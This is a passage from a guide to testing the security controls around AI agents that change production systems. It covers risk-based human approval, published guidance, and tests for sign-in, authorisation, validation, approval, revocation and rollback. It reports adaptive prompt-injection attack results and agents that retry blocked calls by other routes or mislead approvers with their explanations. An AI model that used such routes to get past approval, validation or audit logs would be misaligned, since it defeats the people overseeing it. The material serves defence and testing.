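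Approval is missing mainly because it takes time. AWS lists skipping human review to avoid delay as a common mistake. The Cloud Security Alliance says approving each action becomes meaningless at speeds such as 5,000 operations a minute. Reviewers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment took about 33 seconds per request with the most informative display. At that pace, one reviewer would need about 46 hours to check one minute of such an agent's work.

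Only approval by level of risk is practical at the speed agents work. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* suggests letting read operations run without approval, having one reviewer approve low-risk writes, and applying stricter approval to payments, deletions and external messages. It advises using ordinary code to sort requests by risk, because planted text could cause a model to mark a dangerous request as low-risk.

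### What official and industry guidance recommends

Microsoft's article on agent identity, OpenAI's paper for security teams, and the joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners all appeared in 2026. OWASP has two relevant lists of risks, one for applications built on language models and one for agents. On the first, excessive agency, which means that an agent can do more than it should, rose from sixth place in 2025 to third in 2026, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. OWASP (2025) released the agent list in December 2025, with input from more than 100 contributors. The OWASP row in the table combines the 2025 entry on excessive agency with the agent list's advice on tool misuse, which Velida quotes.

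| Guidance | Whose rights apply | What to check before execution | Examples of actions that need approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | The agent's own, kept to a minimum | Inputs in general, and new tasks against policy | System resets, outbound network traffic, deletion of critical records |
| Microsoft | Those of a dedicated agent identity or a user, with the choice documented | That the tool and action are on an approved list | Deletion, export, changes to privileges |
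| OpenAI | Those of a short-lived token for one task, bound to the agent and whoever started it | That the action is within the task | Sending funds, changing records, contacting customers |
| OWASP | The specific user's, kept to a minimum | The intent and the values in the call | Deletion, transfer, publication |

All four sources agree on the main points. Software outside the model has to enforce the limits, because instructions to the model are not a security boundary. Systems should check authorisation on every request, give agents as few rights as possible and use credentials that expire soon. People should approve high-impact actions.

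A thief can still use a short-lived token before it expires. The agencies also recommend fresh cryptographic proof of identity before every privileged call. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* describes a way to do this by tying the token to a key held by the software that runs the agent, so a stolen token is useless without the key. Cloudflare sells network security, but the idea addresses a weakness in the PocketOS case, where finding a token was enough for the agent to use it.

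Guidance differs on whose identity and rights an agent should use. The agencies, Microsoft and OpenAI want each agent to have its own identity, so that investigators can tell which agent acted. OWASP wants each action to run with the rights of the user behind it. The two recommendations are compatible, and Microsoft's on-behalf-of tokens satisfy both by naming the user and the agent. A company that only gives its agents their own identities can trace a deletion to the agent that made it, but it still has a confused deputy, an agent that can use its own rights on behalf of a user who lacks them. The agencies' main remedy for that is to narrow the agent's rights, which would not have helped with Instagram's password resets.

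The advice has the least detail on checking who gives the instruction. The agencies, Microsoft and OpenAI don't mention MFA, although OpenAI recommends signing staff in through the company's single sign-on. For sign-in, OWASP's entry on excessive agency recommends only OAuth, the standard for giving an application limited access. These organisations may consider MFA too basic to mention, but it is worth including because the ServiceNow flaw was in a chat channel that bypassed it.

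Who should approve is also unclear. The agencies, Microsoft and OpenAI do not require the approver to be someone other than the requester, though OpenAI recommends an independent check. In OWASP's examples the user approves, for instance by reviewing each email an assistant drafts and pressing "send". As at ServiceNow, this does not stop someone who is impersonating the user.

Each of the three papers describes part of bound approval. The agencies recommend cryptographic signatures on authorised commands, Microsoft suggests approvals for single actions and OpenAI prefers grants that expire. None describes an approval that covers one exact set of values and that the system checks again when it makes the change.

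AWS is more specific about approvals, perhaps because it sells software that handles them. It recommends blocking an operation if nobody responds to the approval request in time. A reviewer may approve routine operations in advance, but only for a specific command, pattern of values or resource. AWS advises against approving a whole type of operation in advance. It also distinguishes interactive tools, where the user approves operations, from workflows with a separate reviewer. Companies decide for themselves how strict the approval of risky operations should be.

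The experiments call into question AWS's advice to show reviewers the agent's reasoning along with the proposed action and its possible consequences. The simulation by Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill showed that an agent's explanation can mislead an approver who trusts it. OWASP warns of the same danger in a scenario that Auth0's *How to Fix Five Critical AI Agent Security Risks* retells, in which a finance manager approves an urgent payment to an attacker because the agent's explanation seems trustworthy. OpenAI recommends showing the effect, the affected resource and the destination, and OWASP's agent list recommends a preview of the change.

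## How to test each control and the whole chain

In ten of the 16 cases counted above, a company had the control and the change still went through. To find out whether its controls work, a company has to send them requests they should reject.

### What counts as a pass

A control passes its test only if four things are true:

- The forbidden request fails and its target stays the same.
- The control under test refused the request, and not some other part of the system.
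- The result is the same on every route to the tool, including the agent, the command line, the API, chat channels and old scripts.
- The log records who asked, what they asked for and which control refused.

Neither a policy document nor a model's refusal shows that a control works. If the agent declines to send the call, the control is never tested. Benchmarks such as the one by Zhang and colleagues measure a model's tendency to refuse, which can change with the next model.

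*Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) replayed attacks on several coding agents with strict approval settings. It sensibly credited the approval control only when the product's own records showed that the control had acted, for example by denying a request. If an attack failed without such a record, the paper classed the result as "not reproduced". The logs also showed protected operations that ran without any approval event, which a tester who tried only the terminal would have missed. One product's file tools had no approval step, and another product's search tool started a separate process that the approval rule did not cover.

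Every forbidden request also needs a permitted twin that succeeds, because a tool that is simply broken refuses everything.

The agent's finished work is a poor guide here too. When Santos-Grueiro ran tasks from an established customer-service benchmark, the benchmark's official scorer gave full marks to every unauthorised change because it checks only the final state of the database.

### A test for each control

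Testers should use accounts and objects created for the purpose, so that a failed control costs nothing.

| Control | Forbidden request | Expected result | Permitted twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in checks | A user who has not passed MFA changes a label on an empty test resource | The server refuses and demands MFA | The same change after MFA |
| User-context authorisation | One test user asks the agent to change another's object | The tool refuses | The user changes their own object |
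| Parameter validation | The agent sends a genuine production identifier in a staging task | The code refuses before execution | The same call with a staging identifier |
| Human approval | Someone alters or withdraws a change after approval | The system refuses | The unaltered change runs once |

**Sign-in checks.** The test user needs permission to make the change. Otherwise, the server may refuse the request for that reason and leave the MFA rule untested. On Azure, this user should still be able to list resources, but the update should return the claims challenge. According to Microsoft, the sign-in logs show which application enforced MFA, which helps distinguish Azure's rule from the company's own policy. If the company's policy already stops the user at sign-in, the request never reaches Azure's check.

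The tester should then repeat the update under the agent's own identity. On Azure this should succeed, because the rule exempts such accounts. If it does, another control has to protect whatever that agent can change.

**User-context authorisation.** The two test users should have the same role, so that only ownership separates them. The model may refuse the request before calling the tool, so the tester should also send the call directly to the tool with the first user's token. The tester should then try claiming in the chat to be someone else, sending a call in which the user name and account number belong to different people, and sending a call with no trusted identity. The tool should refuse all of these attempts.

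The log entry matters as much as the refusal. Microsoft recommends recording the agent's identity, the role it used, the resource, the action, the user it acted for and an identifier that links the steps. If the entry shows only a shared service account, the tool can't be checking the user's rights, even if this request failed.

A test of parameter validation has to use a genuine production identifier, because an invented one would fail a simple format check. The hypothetical retailer could create an empty database, register it as production and use its identifier. The agent's token must also be able to reach production. Otherwise the host may refuse the request because of the token's scope, which is a good outcome but doesn't test the validation code.

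The tester should test limits at their edges, for example by sending 89, 90, an empty value and "not a number" to check the retailer's 90-day minimum. The tester should also switch off the service that looks up environments. The gate in *KAIJU* (2026), a design for controlling agents' tool calls, refuses a call if it can't reach the service that decides whether to allow it, and any gate in front of production should do the same.

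**Human approval.** The tester gets approval for a harmless change and then, in separate runs, alters one value, withdraws the approval, lets it expire and sends the change twice. The requester should also try to approve their own change. Further tests can reproduce the failures in the 17 security notices that Santos-Grueiro collected. These include products that, after approval, ran a script that someone had rewritten, arguments that the approval prompt had hidden, or a command on a different machine.

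A company can predict some of these results from its toolkit. Santos-Grueiro reports that neither OpenHands nor LangChain rereads the approval when the tool runs, so both should fail the withdrawal test unless the company has added a check. OpenAI's Agents SDK ties the approval decision to the call's identifier and a fingerprint of its arguments, which should catch an altered value, but withdrawal still needs a separate test.

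The tester should let the agent carry on after each refusal. *KAIJU* points out that an agent that reads why a call failed may rephrase the command or try another tool. Each new route needs its own test. *KAIJU* returns only a general failure to the model, so that the model doesn't learn where the limits are. The detailed reason still has to go into the log, or the tester can't tell which control refused the call.

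Finally, the tester should ask the agent to delete the log entry. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that high-risk agents have no write access to logs, and that systems hold any request to delete audit records until a person approves it.

### Simulators, audit modes and logs

Microsoft's tools can find many mistakes before a live test. Entra's What If tool simulates a sign-in by a user or an agent identity (agent support is in preview). It lists the conditional access policies that would apply and gives the reasons the others would not. An administrator could enter the support engineer and the payments database and see whether somebody had assigned the policy to the agent by mistake.

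The simulation is an estimate, and it can miss a policy if the administrator leaves out a detail. In Microsoft's example, a policy covers high-risk sign-ins from the United States. If the administrator enters the user, application and location but not the risk level, the tool reports that the policy does not apply. It also does not check policies on other services that the target depends on.

In report-only mode, Entra evaluates a policy against real sign-ins and logs what it would have done, without blocking or prompting anyone. The result "user action required", for example, can mean that the policy would have asked for MFA. Microsoft advises testing a change to a live policy by running a copy with the change in report-only mode and comparing the two. Report-only mode can't evaluate policies on user actions, such as registering a new MFA method, the step that Storm-0501 exploited. A company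 has to test a policy on MFA registration by trying to register a method from an unapproved device.

Azure Policy, which checks resource changes against a company's rules, has a similar mode for the MFA requirement. Microsoft's *Tutorial* explains that this audit mode logs each create, update or delete operation by a user who had not passed MFA, but does not block the operation. These entries can reveal forgotten scripts that run under a person's account. The company can then switch the policy to deny, starting with a few low-risk regions.

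A tester also needs to know which logs to check. Entra records sign-ins by an agent identity in the service principal log, sign-ins by an agent's user account among non-interactive user sign-ins, and a person's sign-ins to an agent in the ordinary user log (Microsoft). Administrators can filter by agent type to separate this traffic from the rest. Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns that existing alerts do not recognise the new agent types, so a test should check both that the log has an entry and that an alert reached somebody.

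After changing a policy, the tester needs a new token, because an old one could make a correct policy look broken.

AWS has long offered a comparable tool, a simulator that predicts whether a role may perform an operation without running the operation. Google Cloud's equivalent replays recent access attempts against a proposed policy. These tools predict what a permission policy will decide, but they can't show what happens to requests that bypass the policy, such as one made with a key from a file.

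Tools that evaluate agents test the agent's behaviour rather than the controls around it. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published a governance framework for agents in January 2026 that points to such tools from Microsoft and AWS. The framework advises organisations to test whether an agent calls the right tool with the right permissions and inputs, and whether it asks for human approval when it should. An agent that does all this is less likely to attempt actions the controls should block, but the company still needs to know whether the controls work when the agent misbehaves.

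### Planted requests for approvers

Testing human approval also means measuring how often reviewers notice a bad request, and IMDA recommends auditing this regularly. A company can plant bad requests that would do no harm if approved among the real ones, much as security teams send staff fake phishing emails. For example, the retailer could ask its payments team to approve deleting a disposable database that is labelled as production but appears in no change plan.

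The deployment system must discard every planted request, even if a reviewer approves it, and the company should test this before it plants the first one. Reviewers should know that planted requests exist, but not which ones they are.

Suppose reviewers catch 31 of 40 bad requests, or 78 per cent. Another 40 requests would probably give a different rate. The Wilson method, a standard way of calculating a range for a proportion, gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 62 to 88 per cent. That is enough to conclude that the team falls short of a 90 per cent target, but not to tell whether it catches two-thirds or five-sixths of bad requests. With 78 caught out of 100, the interval would narrow to between 69 and 85 per cent.

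The calculation assumes the misses are independent, but all nine may come from one hurried reviewer or one confusing type of request. The company should record the reviewer and the request type for each miss. If most involve the same type of request, changing what that request shows will probably help more than reminding reviewers to be careful.

Planting too many requests makes reviewers more suspicious than they normally are at work, which spoils the measurement. If the retailer makes four production changes each working day, or about 1,000 a year, 40 planted requests spread over a year would be about one in 26 of those reviewers see. The result would take a year, but planting all 40 in one week would probably overstate how well the team normally catches such requests.

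The company also has to count the genuine requests that reviewers refuse, because someone who refuses everything would catch all 40.

### How many trials are enough

A control that passes every test may still fail sometimes. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

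p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n

If a control has no failures in 60 trials, its true failure rate could still be about 5 per cent. With no failures in 300 trials, it could be about 1 per cent. An attacker who can keep trying will eventually succeed even if the rate is small, as the last column shows.

| Trials with no failure | Highest failure rate consistent with the result | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
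|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | Over 99.9% |
| 60 | 5% | 99% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

The Wilson method gives a slightly higher limit, for example 6 per cent after 60 clean trials. According to ExecutiveGov, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends that evaluators report such ranges and avoid treating scores as absolute measures.

A trial tests a control only if the request reaches it. If a tester runs an agent 60 times and the model declines to make the call in 48 runs, only the other 12 runs test the tool. Even if the tool refuses all 12 calls, no failures in 12 trials is consistent with a failure rate of up to 22 per cent. Sending the calls from a script avoids this problem because the model cannot decline to make them.

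A check written in ordinary code will normally give the same answer to the same call, so sending that call 300 times adds almost nothing. The tester learns more from 300 different calls. Repetition matters when a model or a person makes the decision. IMDA advises running each agent test many times with small variations, because an agent may act differently on the same request.

Repeating an attack can make it much more likely to succeed. In NIST's *Technical Blog* of January 2025, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation described tests of planted instructions against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Across five malicious tasks, an average of 57 per cent of attacks succeeded with one attempt each, and 80 per cent with 25 attempts. Some attacks must have been much harder than others, because if each had had a 57 per cent chance every time, practically all would have worked within 25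 attempts. A company should therefore report results separately for each operation. An average over reading, mailing and deleting could hide a high failure rate for deletion.

### Attackers who adapt

The statistics above apply to the kind of requests the tester sent. A real attacker looks for requests the tester did not think of, so results from a fixed list are usually too optimistic.

In the same NIST work, the strongest existing attack succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 11 per cent of cases. After specialists developed attacks for that model, the best one succeeded in 81 per cent of cases, measured on tasks they had not used during development. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) used adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence being tested, on 12 published defences against planted instructions and against attempts to make models ignore their safety rules. Most of those defences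 had reported almost no successful attacks in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time.

Newer results also show adaptive attacks succeeding more often than fixed ones. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), defences that did well on fixed attacks let through up to half of the adaptive ones. The adaptive tests used 40 cases already known to be vulnerable, so the gap would be smaller on ordinary cases. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that a standard attack succeeded in two of 80 scenarios, while an adaptive one succeeded in six with no more than 25 queries to the target model. These numbers are small, but stronger attacking models also did better in the same tests.

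An adaptive test that finds no successful attacks doesn't prove that a system is safe. *RAISED* (2026) describes an automated attacker that learned from its successes. It had no successes against most of the defended models, so it had nothing to learn from, and the paper does not claim that the defences would withstand a better attacker.

Companies can reuse known attacks instead of inventing their own. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models and found successful attacks against all of them. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. Testers with limited time should therefore start with attacks that have worked on the more resistant models.

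Controls outside the model hold up better than those that rely on it. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations with more than 20,000 attacks by an adaptive attacker trying to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. A filter in ordinary code that checked each reply before delivery let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The filter was given the exact secrets to look for, and a rule for production changes works as well only if people can write it as precisely. An attacker who can't get past such a rule will look for a route around it, which is another reason to test every route.

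### Testing the whole chain

If the first control works, a test that always starts at the beginning never reaches the others. The tester should therefore assume that each earlier control has failed and start from the next one. At the retailer, using test accounts and a disposable copy of the payments database, the steps are:

1. The tester has only the support engineer's password. The sign-in service must refuse.
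2. The tester receives a live session for that account, as though a thief had copied it. The database service must refuse the agent's call because support staff have no rights over payments.
3. The tester receives an account with temporary on-call rights and asks for one day of retention. The validation code must refuse.
4. The same account asks for 90 days. The deployment system must hold the change for the payments team, and must ignore an approval from the account that asked.
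5. A test approver accepts the change and it runs. The company must notice and restore the records.

Each step measures how often a control stops attacks that got past the earlier ones, which is the rate needed for the layered-controls calculation. At ServiceNow, a tester who started the test as a false administrator would have found that nothing after the sign-in stopped the request.

The chain starts at the agent when the attack is a planted instruction. The tester can put an instruction in a customer's complaint and see what the model does. It is quicker to test the other controls by assuming the model follows the instruction and replacing it with a script that always sends the forbidden call.

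Next, the tester sends the same forbidden requests with all four controls on, then again with one control off at a time. The tester does this in a test copy with the same settings as production, never in production itself.

Suppose the retailer sends 50 such requests and none succeeds while all the controls are on. With only parameter validation off, eight succeed. No other control stops those eight, so a single mistake in the validation rules could let them through, and the retailer should add a second control for the worst of them. With only user-context authorisation off, none succeeds. Either the other controls stop the same requests or the authorisation check never worked, and the retailer can find out which by running that check's own test from the table above.

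Production may have a forgotten key or a recently granted administrator role that the test copy lacks. The harmless tests for each control should therefore also run against production, on the disposable objects.

### Rollback and revocation

Some unauthorised changes will get past the controls, so a company also has to rehearse its response. Microsoft advises teams to practise disabling the agent's identity, replacing its credentials and reversing its actions, as they would test any other feature.

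To test revocation, the tester gives an agent a long, harmless task, such as updating a counter in a test database every few seconds, then disables the agent's identity and measures how long the updates continue. An attacker would have that long to keep making changes. In Entra, disabling the identity stops the agent from receiving new tokens, but a token it already holds may keep working until it expires.

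Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* describes three conditional access policies that together block agent identities, agents' user accounts and people who sign in to agents. It recommends trying them in report-only mode first, because existing agents may fail. The block on agent identities may miss some agents, because those from older versions of Microsoft's tools may run as ordinary service principals, and some Microsoft products may fall back to such accounts when agent identities are unavailable. The tester should look for calls from these accounts after the block and try every old API key once the company has replaced it.

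To test rollback, the team should delete a disposable database of sample records, restore it and compare the contents with the original. It should then repeat the test, this time emptying the tables, since Railway's recovery period, for example, covers a deleted volume but not a wiped one. The team should also try to delete the backup with the agent's token and confirm that the attempt fails. Whoever is on duty at the weekend should run the drill from the written instructions and time it from the moment the data disappears, since most of PocketOS's outage passed before the restoration began.

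### When to test again

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend evaluating agents under changes in tools, models and access to resources. Microsoft says a material change to a workflow should require new approval. Suppliers' updates can also undo a control that once worked. Santos-Grueiro cites a faulty update to Jenkins Pipeline, software that automates releases. After the update, Jenkins Pipeline rebuilt a script even though someone had revoked its approval.

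How often to repeat a test depends on the time and effort it takes. Scripted calls to a tool take seconds, so a company can run them after every release or permission change. Tests that involve the model need many runs, and the company should repeat them whenever it changes the model, its instructions or its tools. Planted requests can continue all year. The revocation and rollback drills take people's time, but a company should run them before it first gives an agent access to production, and again whenever it adds a kind of credential or a place to store data.
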